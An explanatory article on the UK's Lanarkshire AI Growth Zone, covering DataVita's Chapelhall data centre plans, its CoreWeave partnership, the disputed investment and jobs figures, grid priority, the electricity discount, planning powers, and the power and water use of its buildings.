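# The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and DataVita's Data Centre Project in Scotland

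## What the UK government announced in January 2026

The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone is a site in North Lanarkshire, east of Glasgow, where the Scottish company DataVita plans to build a large group of data centres for artificial intelligence. Sites that the UK government designates as AI Growth Zones get help with power, energy costs and planning. Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, announced the zone on 29 January 2026. It was the fifth in the UK and the first in Scotland.

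Kendall's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), issued a press release that day, *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities* (UK Government), and a shorter written statement to MPs, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (UK Parliament, 2026). Scottish Financial Review's *DataVita AI Zone aims for £8bn investment, 3,400 jobs* quotes at length from DataVita's own account. The three texts agree on the outline of the plan but differ on some details.

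The zone centres on DataVita's campus at Chapelhall, a village next to Airdrie and close to the M8 motorway between Glasgow and Edinburgh, where one data centre was already running. DSIT told MPs that the whole site covers 9,000 acres (about 36 square kilometres). Data centres would need only a small part of that. The government's release also mentions supporting infrastructure and a "renewables park". DataVita plans what it calls Innovation Parks, with laboratories, robotics research space and advanced manufacturing units, according to Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita’s North Lanarkshire site named UK AI Growth Zone*.

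### The companies

DataVita has run the Chapelhall data centre since 2016. It was the building's first occupier and later bought it from a group of private investors with £45 million from its parent company, according to Data Centre Solutions' *DataVita acquires Fortis data centre in major deal*. The market research firm DC Byte dates the purchase to May 2021, lists a second DataVita site in Glasgow, and describes the business as colocation (renting out space for other organisations' servers) and managed IT services. The Scottish National Investment Bank, a public development bank that agreed in August 2026 to lend to DataVita, says the company's customers include central government, local authorities and universities. The growth zone would take DataVita beyond this ordinary data centre work into a much larger and more specialised business.

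DataVita's parent company is HFD Group, which FinTech Scotland describes as a Scottish family business. It mainly develops, builds and manages commercial and industrial buildings, according to the Uptime Institute, which certifies the reliability of data centres.

CoreWeave, the other company in the announcement, is an American firm that rents out computing power for AI. Its customers include many of the leading AI laboratories. It started in 2017 and listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in March 2025, according to CoreWeave (2025), a press release issued during President Trump's state visit to the UK that September. In the same release, the company announced a £1.5 billion phase of investment in UK data centres, on top of £1 billion from the year before, and named DataVita as its partner in Scotland. The two companies were working together at least four months before the site became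 a growth zone. In January, Ben Richardson, the managing director of CoreWeave International, spoke of "this £1.5 billion investment with DataVita", but in September CoreWeave had said the sum was for the UK as a whole, with the Scottish site as one part of it. CoreWeave has since leased the first AI capacity at Chapelhall.

### What an AI data centre is, and how the industry measures one

A data centre is a building full of computers, with equipment to power and cool them. AI data centres do most of their computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images and can do a very large number of simple calculations at once. An AI model is made up of billions of numbers. Training the model and using it to answer questions both consist mainly of multiplying those numbers in enormous batches, which GPUs do well. CoreWeave plans to install Nvidia's Grace Blackwell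 Ultra chips at DataVita's site.

These chips use a lot of electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Samson (2026) notes in *Will Scotland benefit from the AI data centre boom?* that AI data centres can place huge demands on water as well as power, depending on their design. DataVita intends to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid, and expects to consume almost no water.

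Developers give the size of a data centre in megawatts, rather than floor area or number of chips, because the electricity supply limits how much computing the building can hold. Owners can replace the chips every few years, but a bigger power connection is much harder to get.

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of using or producing electricity, just as miles per hour is a rate of travel. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of energy used or produced at a rate of one MW for an hour. A data centre drawing 500 MW uses 500 MWh in an hour, and would use 4.38 million MWh if it ran at that level for all 8,760 hours of a year. The UK Government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), the policy paper that set out the terms of the programme, gives the size of a typical large data centre in MW and the discount on its electricity in pounds per MWh.

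A wind or solar farm's rating in MW is the most it can produce in good conditions, and its average output over a year is well below that. Batteries are also rated in MW, but they only store electricity from other sources. So 1,000 MW (one gigawatt, or GW) of wind, solar and batteries does not supply twice the electricity that a 500 MW data centre needs.

### The headline figures

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
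|---|---|---|
| £8.2 billion | Private investment | DataVita, according to the UK Government |
| 500 MW | Data centre capacity | DataVita; DSIT gave MPs the figure as "up to 500MW of compute" |
| More than 1 GW | Wind, solar and battery storage, with direct cables to the data centres | DataVita alone |
| More than 3,400 | Jobs: around 800 in AI and data centre work, the rest in construction | DataVita, according to the UK Government; DSIT has reportedly since given another origin |
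| Up to £543 million | A community fund, over 15 years | DataVita and the UK Government |

In the notes at the foot of the release, DSIT explained that DataVita had supplied the jobs and investment figures "as part of their proposals to develop the site". DSIT added that DataVita must meet agreed milestones and comply with legal and regulatory requirements for the zone to keep its status. Neither point appears in the body of the release, where ministers presented the investment and the jobs without qualification.

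The sources differ on whether the £8.2 billion had been secured. DSIT described it as "committed" in the release, but wrote in its statement to MPs on the same day that the zone "will crowd in" the money, meaning that public action will draw in private investment. Scottish Financial Review, working from DataVita's announcement, wrote that the company was "aiming to secure" it. Money is committed when an investor has agreed to spend it, and the only large investment in the release with a named investor is CoreWeave's £1.5 billion. The statement to MPs is the safer guide to what the government knew in January.

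An earlier zone gives some reason to treat such totals with care. The government had said that its zone in North East England was set to attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later used a freedom of information request to ask what the figure meant, and that DSIT replied that it was an estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply.

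According to EuropeanPowell in the same article, DSIT told the countryside charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland that it had produced the 3,400 jobs figure for Lanarkshire by scaling down the one for the North East zone. That does not match the note in the January release, which lists DataVita as the source. The account is second-hand, and EuropeanPowell is the pen name of a critic of the programme who advised on Spotlight on Corruption's report about it. But it describes a reply from the department, and if it is right, the Lanarkshire figure did not come from a count of the jobs this project needs.

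The application for growth zone status might settle the matter, but it is not public. The Scottish Government holds a copy and refused to release it in May 2026, saying it contains "commercially confidential assumptions" about a live project (Scottish Government, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Growth Zone correspondence*, 2026).

DataVita and DSIT have also used the 500 MW figure in different ways. DataVita wrote of 500 MW of "AI-ready data centre capacity", which could mean the power used by the computers or by the whole site. Most reports have used this phrase. DSIT told MPs that on-site renewable energy would power up to 500 MW of "compute", which would normally mean the computers alone. In its press release, however, DSIT wrote that DataVita was planning to generate more than 500 MW of power on the site within four years. DataVita expects a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15, meaning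 that the whole building would use 1.15 times as much electricity as its computers. The site would therefore need 575 MW if the computers used 500 MW, whereas a total of 500 MW would leave about 435 MW for the computers.

In January, DSIT said the energy for the zone "will be drawn from on-site renewables". In July, Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reported a Guardian investigation which found that the developers had misrepresented their plans for powering the site. On 18 August, the UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* announced bank loans for the first two buildings. It said renewables would still meet the site's needs "overwhelmingly", but now "thanks to Scotland's low-carbon energy mix", which describes the public grid. The jobs total and the community fund were the same as in January.

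Under the January announcement, DataVita would also provide 50 apprenticeships, and HFD Group would give a separate £1 million a year to local charities and community groups. The partners would look into piping waste heat to University Hospital Monklands, a new hospital nearby. Kirsty McNeill, a minister in the Scotland Office, said the UK government itself was investing £5 million in the zone.

### The zone's place in the UK programme

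AI Growth Zones come from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government and ministers accepted in full the day it was published in January 2025. The plan called for a twentyfold increase in the UK's computing capacity for AI, and the zones were one of the main ways to achieve this, as the trade body techUK explains in *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone*. They also had a regional purpose. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the plan proposed steering investment towards places with existing energy capacity, such as post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland. North Lanarkshire is a post-industrial area that was once a centre of coal and steel.

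Four zones came before it:

- Oxfordshire, at Culham
- North East England, around Newcastle and Blyth, which the government announced in September 2025
- North Wales, on Anglesey and at Trawsfynydd
- South Wales, which followed in November 2025

DSIT estimated that all five AI Growth Zones would bring at least £28.2 billion of private investment and up to 15,000 jobs. On those figures, Lanarkshire accounts for 29% of the investment and 23% of the jobs. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* points out that the totals mostly describe commitments and forecasts, not operating data centres.

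The government has changed since the zone was announced. Andy Burnham's Labour government has kept the programme and, alongside its 2026 Budget, announced a Data Centre Covenant with five tests that large data centres must meet to qualify for state help (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*).

The UK and Scottish governments both have a say over the Lanarkshire site. The UK government largely controls energy policy, so it can offer a growth zone in Scotland an earlier grid connection or cheaper electricity. Planning is devolved to Scotland, where councils decide most applications under the Scottish Government's national policy. In the 2025 policy paper, UK ministers confined their main planning reforms to England and promised only to "work with devolved administrations" elsewhere. *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced*, by the law firm CMS, makes the same distinction and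 adds that Scottish policy already treats green data centres as national developments, which planning authorities must support in their plans. Kendall could therefore name the site a growth zone but not give DataVita permission to build on it. The company had to apply to North Lanarkshire Council for its next data centre there, as Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall* reports.

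The Scottish Government welcomed the announcement. Richard Lochhead, its business minister, said that his government and its enterprise agencies had "worked closely with prospective Scottish sites" throughout the bidding. Its direct contact with DataVita and CoreWeave appears to have come late, though. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Scottish Government listed only one meeting with them about the zone before January, an "introductory discussion" in December 2025. Officials had, however, also drafted a due diligence paper to support a Scottish bid.

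North Lanarkshire Council seems to have had even less contact with the UK government. Spotlight on Corruption looked for exchanges, other than the formal applications, between the affected councils and DSIT's ministers and most senior officials before each zone was designated. EuropeanPowell reports that Spotlight on Corruption found none for North Lanarkshire. Kendall did meet a residents' organisation, the Chapelhall Community Development Group, on 29 January, the day of the announcement.

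## What AI Growth Zone status gives a site

A site needs an application to become an AI Growth Zone. Regional and local authorities anywhere in the UK can apply, as can data centre developers and energy companies. The UK Government's guidance for applicants, *AI Growth Zones* (2025), sets out the criteria. Applicants who wanted a decision in summer 2025 had to apply by the end of May, and the scheme has stayed open since, with no closing date.

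### The criteria

The most demanding requirement is to show that the site will have at least 500 MW of power capacity by 2030. Applicants can send a letter confirming a connection agreement or an allocation of capacity, either from a transmission company or from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs Britain's electricity system. Or they can propose a "credible behind-the-meter solution", which means generation on the customer's own side of the electricity meter, such as a wind farm with a direct cable. For this second option, DSIT wants technical documents, such as feasibility studies, outline agreements with suppliers and a timetable for permits.

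Applicants must also provide:

- proof that they own or control at least 100 acres (about 40 hectares), available for building by 2028
- existing planning permission, or a "robust and deliverable plan" to get full consent by 2028
- written confirmation from the water supplier that there is enough water for 500 MW of AI infrastructure
- letters of support from the local councils
- details of the delivery team and its plans for managing risk

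DSIT favours good fibre connections, an uncongested local grid, nearby land for renewables, and local benefits such as jobs and training. The guidance contains no scores or weights, so an outsider cannot tell how much a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another.

Applicants must list the help they want from government, but DSIT warned that its ability to speed up power connections is "extremely limited" and that a site relying mainly on ministers to bring its connection forward considerably is unlikely to be viable. Five months later, in *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, the UK Government claimed that its new measures would cut the wait for power by up to five years, but most of the powers and rules this depended on were not yet in place. DSIT has not updated the guidance since June 2025.

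### Who decides, and how a site could lose its status

DSIT decides which sites become AI Growth Zones. In *AI Growth Zones*, a written answer of 8 January, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told MPs that the first four zones had come through "a formal application process". He added that DSIT would use "targeted site engagement" to confirm more, which suggests that officials can approach promising sites themselves. Three weeks later he designated Lanarkshire in a written statement.

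Under the November policy paper, each zone then gets an account manager and a taskforce. Part of the taskforce works on local benefits, and the rest brings developers, utilities and officials together to sort out delays. A Delivery Unit inside DSIT was to run this from January 2026. According to Dods Political Intelligence, by September, after Burnham reorganised Whitehall, the government had not publicly confirmed which department the unit belonged to.

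To keep its status, the zone must continue to meet these criteria and reach its agreed milestones. DSIT did not list the milestones when it announced the zone. The policy paper contains no procedure for withdrawing status and no deadline after which a stalled site would lose it, and the department's web page for the paper (DSIT, 2025) shows no revision since publication. Ministers could presumably end the status by announcement, much as they gave it. DataVita would then lose its claim to the electricity discount and to priority for grid capacity, but would keep any planning permission, because that comes from the council.

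### Priority for grid connections

A developer must apply for capacity to connect a large data centre to the grid, then wait in a queue. In Scotland, close to 30 data centre projects in the queue are seeking about 9.7 GW between them, according to NESO figures in Modern Scot's *Scottish Data Centres Are Seeking 9.7GW of Grid Capacity* (2026). That is enough for nineteen sites the size of the Lanarkshire plan. The government regards some of the demand in Britain's queue as speculative, with developers holding places for projects they may never build and delaying those behind them.

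In the policy paper, the government proposed two ways of moving growth zones ahead in the grid connection queue. When a project leaves the queue, a reallocation mechanism would offer the freed capacity first to zones and other strategically important projects. A reservation mechanism would hold capacity for such a project at a particular connection point. In January 2026, energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed in a written answer, *National Grid*, that the government would use powers in the Planning and Infrastructure Act to do both.

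The detailed rules have taken longer. Shanks's department proposed ways to curb speculation in the UK Government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), a consultation that opened on 11 March, according to DLA Piper's *Energy regulatory update UK March*. The energy regulator, Ofgem, followed in July with *Curate* (2026), which proposes that data centre developers pay a commitment fee and reach set milestones to keep their place in the queue. Ofgem took responses until 16 September. If the fee drives out weak projects, it will free the capacity that the reallocation mechanism is meant to give to growth zones. But neither consultation moved any site up the queue by itself.

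These measures apply in Scotland because the UK government and Ofgem regulate the electricity network across Great Britain. CMS lists priority access among the benefits for the Lanarkshire site. Every data centre project in a zone is also eligible for the Connections Accelerator Service, in which engineers look for ways around connection delays. The government planned to start a pilot of the service before the end of 2025.

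A developer might also build its own high-voltage lines and substations to reach the grid, where this would be quicker than waiting for the network company. The policy paper describes a "build and transfer" option, in which the network company takes over the finished equipment and operates it, and a "build and operate" option, in which the developer keeps ownership. The government promised only to explore these options with Ofgem and make any rule changes they need, so growth zone status alone did not give DataVita a right to build such a link. The private wires that DataVita plans are separate from these options because they would connect its own generators to its data centres.

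### The electricity discount

The discount exists because Scotland often has more wind power than it can use, and the transmission lines to England can carry only part of the surplus. When the lines are full, NESO pays Scottish wind farms to generate less and pays power stations south of the bottleneck, often gas-fired ones, to make up the difference. These payments are called constraint costs, and electricity customers pay for them through their bills.

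If the lines are full and Scottish wind farms could produce another 500 MW, a data centre in Lanarkshire could use that electricity, and NESO would not have to pay the wind farms to stop. The same data centre near London would need 500 MW from other power stations, and the Scottish surplus would still go to waste. But the Lanarkshire site saves this money only when the lines are full. A data centre runs day and night, and on a calm day it adds to demand in Scotland as it would anywhere else.

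The government wants to pass some of this saving to data centres in growth zones. The maximum discount is £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East of England, and zones elsewhere get no discount. The scheme would exempt data centres from part of the charges that electricity users normally pay towards the system, rather than give them a grant. Network charges and levies for government energy policies make up a significant part of a typical bill, as CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) explains, so there is room for a large exemption.

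According to the policy paper, there will be "no additional cost for other electricity billpayers". This holds only if a data centre lowers constraint costs by at least as much as the discount it receives on its charges. When it published the paper, the government had not yet decided how to calculate the discount.

If the Lanarkshire site ran at 500 MW all year, it would use 4.38 million MWh. At £24 per MWh, the discount could be worth at most about £105 million a year.

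The government gives a lower figure, estimating that its measures would save a 500 MW data centre up to £80 million a year, but it does not show the calculation. At £24 per MWh, £80 million corresponds to 3.33 million MWh, which is what the data centre would use in a year at an average of 76% of full power. That is more realistic than assuming it runs at full power all year.

Both sums assume that all the electricity comes from the grid. CMS describes the discount as applying to "power from the grid", but DataVita plans to get much of its electricity through private wires. If those wires met half of the site's needs, the maximum would fall to about £53 million. Because the site's own wind farms would produce most on windy days, when Scotland has a surplus, it would draw most heavily on the grid on calm days, when extra demand does nothing to reduce constraint costs. A discount that closely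 followed the real savings could therefore be worth rather little to a site that generated its own power.

Timing also limits the discount's value. The government plans to start it in April 2027 and review it in 2030, around when DataVita expects to reach 500 MW. Until then the site will be smaller, and it would receive at most £21 million a year for each 100 MW of constant demand from the grid. techUK's *DESNZ unveils plans to cut bills and reform the energy system* describes a government plan to reduce constraint costs by speeding up critical transmission works and creating a long-term market for customers who can use more electricity when there is a surplus. If that succeeds, there will be smaller savings to share by the time of the review.

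The discount still appears to have no legal force. The April 2027 date was always "subject to legislative timetables", and the government said it would consult first. In April 2026, with less than a year to go, ministers still described the consultation as yet to come. On 20 April, Shanks (2026), in *Electricity*, told MPs that the government was "bringing forward a consultation". A week later, Shanks (2026), in *Energy*, wrote that the Department for Business and Trade "will consult" on options for supporting electricity costs in the zones. On 6 December, the Scottish Greens objected to the policy in *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres* because it would cut data centres' bills when households face an increase.

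### Planning help and local money

Much of the rest of the package stops at the Scottish border.

| Measure in the policy paper | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| National planning policy that gives significant weight to growth zones | England |
| Powers to protect zone land from other development | England |
| Ministers taking over planning decisions from councils | England |
| Faster consent for nationally significant projects | England |
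| A £4.5 million national team of planning advisers | Not stated |
| Councils keeping all growth in business rates for 25 years | England |
| Up to £5 million for local AI schemes | Every zone |

CMS includes the powers to protect land when explaining what the Lanarkshire designation means for property investors, but the policy paper lists them under a heading that limits them to England. It is less clear whether the planning advisers will cover Scotland, because the government intends them to give advice and grants to "Local Planning Authorities" considering AI data centres but did not specify which nations.

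The £5 million that McNeill mentioned in January is the standard sum for each zone, described in the policy paper as "up to an initial £5 million". It funds research, start-ups and help for local people and businesses to adopt AI, but not data centres. At full scale, the maximum electricity discount would be worth about twenty times as much in one year.

Business rates, the tax on commercial property, work differently for AI Growth Zones in England and Scotland. The government expects an English council to gain £5 million to £10 million a year from each completed site, but North Lanarkshire Council has no such arrangement. Scotland has the Business Growth Accelerator, a relief for new buildings that helps developers and their tenants. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland’s first AI growth zone*, a new data centre could pay no rates for 12 months after completion. If a new building is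 empty, no rates are due until someone moves in, and the first tenant then gets 12 months of relief.

The policy paper also names the National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance, which supports British exporters, as possible sources of finance for zone projects. The fund later guaranteed part of DataVita's bank loans.

### How the government chose Lanarkshire

Apatura also had plans for a large AI data centre in North Lanarkshire, on the former steelworks site at Ravenscraig. When DSIT announced the discount in November 2025, Scottish Construction Now's *Scotland’s AI data centres to get cheaper electricity under UK plans* named Apatura's project as the flagship. DSIT has not publicly explained why it preferred DataVita's Chapelhall site.

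The application would show how DataVita met the 500 MW test, but the Scottish Government withheld its copy as commercially sensitive. NESO refers people who want information about applications to DSIT. The UK Government wrote in its January press release that DataVita planned to generate more than 500 MW on the site within four years, or by January 2030. That closely matches the criterion of 500 MW by 2030, and suggests that DataVita relied at least partly on its own generation to qualify. If it did, the later doubts about its plans for on-site power also call into question whether the site still meets the criteria.

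The Scottish Government released its due diligence paper but blacked out passages about other proposed sites, so officials had evidently looked at more than one. It also released a briefing and a note from its December 2025 meeting with the companies. After the designation, it met DataVita and North Lanarkshire Council for "informal" updates on 13 March and 15 May 2026. It holds no agenda or minutes for either meeting.

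Another request covered contacts about the choice of site between the Scottish Government and DSIT's ministers and most senior officials. The Scottish Government published its reply, *Discussions about the selection of North Lanarkshire as an AI Growth Zone* (2026), in August and withheld only some civil servants' personal details. The two governments therefore seem to have been in touch about the selection at a senior level, even though the Scottish Government had little direct contact with the companies.

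The developers knew about the designation before the public did. The Herald's *Secret talks ahead of planned Lanarkshire AI data centre* describes emails that a local conservation group obtained from NatureScot, Scotland's nature agency. On 20 January, a NatureScot board member told the agency's chair and chief executive in confidence that HFD expected the site to become "Scotland’s first and only AI Growth Zone" on 29 January. The board member was trying to arrange a meeting for HFD, which took place in March. The day before the email, DataVita had given formal notice that it would seek planning permission on two sites covering 212 hectares of mainly green belt land. Campaigners complained of secrecy. HFD replied that a responsible developer talks to the nature agency early, and that it had begun the public planning process before the announcement so that residents would have a right to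 be consulted.

*Zoned Out*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, found that the government had held no national public consultation on growth zones and no independent consultation in the places it chose. Across all five zones, ministers and the most senior officials had held one meeting with local authorities before designation. They met no environmental groups, while 84% of ministers' meetings with outside organisations about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. The count excludes meetings held by more junior officials, who may well have spoken to councils. DSIT's criteria require a letter of support from the local council, so North Lanarkshire Council should have written one. If it did, the letter is probably in the application that the Scottish Government withheld.

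### Whether designation speeds projects up

The main attempt to measure the effect of the zones comes from Search Acumen, a property data company. It used a freedom of information request to count the relevant planning permissions that councils had granted in zone areas. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports the results for two of them:

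| Council area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Zone named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Oxfordshire (Culham) | 8 | 5 | 1 | January 2025 |
| North Tyneside (North East zone) | not given | 4 | 10 | September 2025 |

Planning permissions fell in South Oxfordshire in the year after it got the first zone. They more than doubled in North Tyneside, but many of those projects were in the planning system before the area joined a zone. Andrew Lloyd, Search Acumen's managing director, said that the data "offers no reassurance" to developers who count on zone status to speed up consent. Many of the applications in the zones were minor, and many still awaited a decision.

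This is weak evidence in either direction. The numbers are very small, the decline in South Oxfordshire had started before the designation, and the analysis does not compare the zones with similar places outside them. Data Centre Review points out that a count of permissions also misses projects that developers are still preparing. Figures for 2025 cannot measure any effect in Lanarkshire, which became a zone only in January 2026. The analysis does show that the quick surge in approvals ministers had hoped for had not appeared by the end of 2025.

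The government does not appear to have replied to the analysis. It last gave a general account of the zones three months earlier, when Baroness Lloyd (2026) told the House of Lords in *AI Growth Zones* that investors had committed over £28 billion and that delivery was "underway across multiple sites". She gave no figures for planning or construction.

Progress in the other zones has been mixed. In South Wales, the computing company Nebius has agreed to install AI equipment at a data centre campus in Newport, the first customer commitment announced in that zone. On Anglesey, a £1 billion data centre project has outline permission, but Trawsfynydd, the other half of the North Wales zone, has no plans yet, according to the construction data firm Barbour ABI. In the North East, OpenAI paused its Stargate UK investment in the spring of 2026 despite the area's AI Growth Zone status. Asked how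 the pause affected the zone, Narayan (2026) replied in *AI Growth Zones* that there had been "no change to energy pricing" since the zone was announced.

The effect of the status in Lanarkshire is hard to separate from what DataVita would have done anyway. The company's first Chapelhall data centre and its partnership with CoreWeave both predate the zone, and Data Centre Review's *DataVita submits £850m DV4 plans in Scotland’s first AI Growth Zone* calls further expansion there "almost inevitable". The loan guarantee is the most plausible effect so far, because the government had said in advance that the National Wealth Fund would look to support projects in the zones. DV4, the data centre DataVita proposed after the designation, will be a better test of whether the status speeds up planning. As of September, its application was on Scotland's normal four-month timetable for major developments,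 and a decision was possible around the turn of the year.

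## The data centres built, under construction and proposed

DataVita runs one data centre at Chapelhall, is building a second next door and has applied to build a third. Another HFD company has given notice of a possible fourth on farmland near Newhouse. DV2 is not among these because it is a small 1 MW site in Glasgow, outside the growth zone.

| Building | Status | Capacity | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
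| DV1 | Running, with an expansion under way | 24 MW, rising to 40 MW | Expansion possibly by the end of 2026 |
| DV3 | Under construction | Not published | No separate date published |
| DV4 | Application with the council | 120 MW, according to a press report | 2029, on an outside estimate |
| South Langridge Farm | Notice of a future application | Not published | Not published |

### DV1 and DV3

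DV1 opened in 2016. *DV1 Chapelhall*, a project page by the construction consultancy Gardiner & Theobald, describes a 10,000-square-metre building with four independent data halls, the rooms that hold the computers. They have space for 2,000 racks, the tall metal frames that hold the servers. DV1 has a Tier III certificate from the Uptime Institute, which means staff can take any part of the power or cooling system out of service for maintenance without shutting down the computers.

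Sources differ on how much power DV1 had before its expansion. New Project Media's *DataVita receives approval from North Lanarkshire Council for DV3 data centre plans* gives 24 MW, citing DataVita's website. datacenterHawk's *DataVita · DV1* lists 13 MW of "critical power", the supply reserved for the computers. Data Center Dynamics' *Scotland’s DataVita to double data center capacity to 40MW* implies about 20 MW. DataVita fitted out the building in phases, so some of these figures may be older than others.

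A national estimate gives some reason to prefer the lower figures for DV1. *Waste Heat from Data Centres*, a review that the engineering firm AECOM wrote for Scottish Enterprise, Scotland's economic development agency, puts the computing capacity of all Scottish data centres in 2025 at under 30 MW. If DV1's computers could use 24 MW, that one building would have had at least 80% of the total.

The expansion will take DV1 to 40 MW, mostly by supplying far more power to each rack. According to Data Center Dynamics, the new racks will handle up to 400 kilowatts (kW) each, compared with a traditional 4 kW. At 400 kW each, 100 racks would use 40 MW, whereas a full set of 2,000 racks at 4 kW would use 8 MW.

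DV3 is a new three-storey building on a cleared 4.4-acre (1.8-hectare) plot on York Road, close to DV1. It received planning approval in January 2026. New Project Media noted then that its computing capacity was unclear, and DataVita does not appear to have published a figure since. CoreWeave has leased the building, and banks have lent against it. Danny Quinn, DataVita's managing director, said in August that "every megawatt is contracted".

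Quinn made that remark in the Scottish National Investment Bank's announcement of the loans. He added that work was "well advanced on site" and that "the first facility completes this year". He did not name the facility, but it seems more likely to be DV1's expansion, because that building already existed and DataVita had announced the work in 2022.

DataVita does not appear to have announced by early December that either project was complete, or that CoreWeave had installed any chips. The last clear report on DV3 is from September, when it was still under construction. The lack of an announcement does not prove a delay, since the year had a few weeks left and companies do not always publicise a handover. Even once a building was finished, CoreWeave would still have to install, connect and test its equipment before it could sell AI computing from the site.

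### DV4 and the farm near Newhouse

DV4 would stand on land at Lancaster Avenue in Chapelhall. Public Notice Portal's *Chapelhall, Lanarkshire* (2026), which reproduces a newspaper notice from June, names the applicant as HFD Renewables Ltd. After consulting residents, the developers lowered the maximum height from 30 metres to 26 metres and moved the outdoor equipment to the south of the building, away from homes. They would also plant about 1,000 metres of native hedgerow, at least twice the length they would remove.

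DataVita's announcement of the application gives the height, the construction cost and targets for energy and water, but no capacity in MW. The 120 MW figure comes from Data Centre Review, which wrote that DataVita was "reportedly targeting" it. The article does not specify whether the figure covers the whole site or only the computers. It compares the figure with a planning threshold based on a project's electrical power capacity, which slightly suggests the figure covers the whole site, but the writer may not have considered the distinction.

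Cooling and other equipment also use power, so a data centre's computers get only part of the site's total. DataVita is targeting a PUE (total site power divided by the power its computers use) below 1.25 for DV4. At exactly 1.25, a 120 MW site would have 96 MW for its computers, while 120 MW of computers would need a 150 MW site.

Data Centre Review estimates that DV4 could be operating by 2029 if DataVita gets permission around the turn of the year and starts building soon afterwards. DataVita expects construction to take two years. However, it has applied only for permission in principle, so it would need approval for the detailed design before building.

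Much less is public about the fourth site. STV News' *Data centre plans for land near farm as council given notice* reports that HFD Renewables NL is considering a data centre at South Langridge Farm, along with other buildings, a substation and battery storage. The substation and batteries might need a separate application. The company notified the council that it intended to consult the public before applying. The report gives no capacity, building size or completion date, though the proposed substation suggests that the company expects to use a lot of power there.

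### How much of the 500 MW has a building behind it

The published capacities, 40 MW at DV1 after its expansion and 120 MW at DV4, add up to 160 MW, or 32% of the 500 MW target. DV1's existing 24 MW, the only part known to be running, is less than 5% of the target. If DataVita meant 500 MW of new capacity, DV1 would contribute only the extra 16 MW, and the total would fall to 136 MW, or 27%.

DV3 will add to this, and the size of its plot gives a very rough idea of how much. If the building covered half of the plot, its three storeys would have about 27,000 square metres of floor. Scottish Enterprise estimates that an AI data centre of 10,000 square metres might have a capacity of 12 to 20 MW or more, which would put DV3 at about 32 to 54 MW or more. At the density planned for DV1, about 40 MW in 10,000 square metres, DV3 could reach 108 MW.

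On those assumptions, the three Chapelhall buildings would provide between 192 and 268 MW. At least 232 MW of the target would then have to come from South Langridge Farm or from buildings that DataVita has not yet proposed. The target may also have covered a wider area at first. When DataVita announced the expansion of DV1, it described 500 MW as a goal for "central Scotland" within five years.

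The timing is also tight. The growth zone criteria require 500 MW of power by 2030, though they don't require enough finished data centres to use it all. DV4 would open only about a year before then, and the developers have not yet applied for anything larger.

### How a building like DV4 works

Apart from the computers, most of the equipment in an AI data centre either supplies electricity or removes heat. DataVita has not published a detailed design for DV4, but the main steps in supplying power and removing heat are much the same in any building of this kind.

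Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage, and transformers reduce the voltage to a level the equipment can use. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that takes over immediately if the grid fails. From there it goes to the racks, where the chips turn nearly all of it into heat. A 400 kW rack gives off as much heat as 200 ordinary 2 kW electric heaters, in a space about the size of a wardrobe.

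Air cannot carry away that much heat from such a small space, so AI data centres pump liquid through cold plates, which are fixed against the chips and made of metal. The warm liquid flows to a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to a separate loop of water that runs to coolers outside. Scottish Enterprise notes that most modern data centres also use some air cooling to remove the heat that the liquid does not pick up.

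DV4 would use a sealed cooling system that releases heat to the outside air, with help from refrigeration when the weather is too warm. The refrigeration should run less often in Scotland's cool climate, which saves electricity. Many data centres elsewhere evaporate water instead, which works well but continually uses up water.

### A year at full load

DataVita has set upper limits for DV4's energy and water use. The table shows the annual use these limits would allow if the computers ran at full power all year, with a PUE of exactly 1.25 and 0.05 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) the computers used.

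| | If 120 MW is the computers alone | If 120 MW is the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the computers | 120 MW | 96 MW |
| Power for the whole site | 150 MW | 120 MW |
| Electricity used by the computers | 1.05 million MWh | 0.84 million MWh |
| Electricity used by the whole site | 1.31 million MWh | 1.05 million MWh |
| Water | 53 million litres | 42 million litres |

Actual use would probably be lower, because data centres rarely run at full load all year. Scottish Enterprise assumes 75% of full load in its own example.

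DV4's energy target is not especially strict. Scottish Enterprise finds that most data centres have a PUE between 1.1 and 1.3, though DataVita calls the target better than the recognised European benchmark for cool climates. DV4's limit is 1.25, whereas DataVita gives 1.15 for DV1 and expected the same for the growth zone as a whole. With 120 MW of computers, the higher figure would use another 12 MW, or about 105,000 MWh over a year, though DV4 may well do better than its limit.

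The water limit is also very loose for a sealed system. DataVita says DV4 would need less top-up water in a year than one Scottish resident uses at home, which is some tens of thousands of litres, and the limit would allow hundreds of times as much.

Scottish Enterprise's example supports a figure much closer to DataVita's practical estimate. In it, a 100 MW data centre with closed-loop cooling uses about 100,000 litres of water a year, plus around 120,000 litres to fill the system at the start. Scaled up to 120 MW of computers at full load, that would be about 160,000 litres a year. An evaporative system of that size would use between 500 million and 1 billion litres a year. If DataVita builds the cooling system it describes, DV4 should use very little water, though its formal target would allow much more.

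### Backup power

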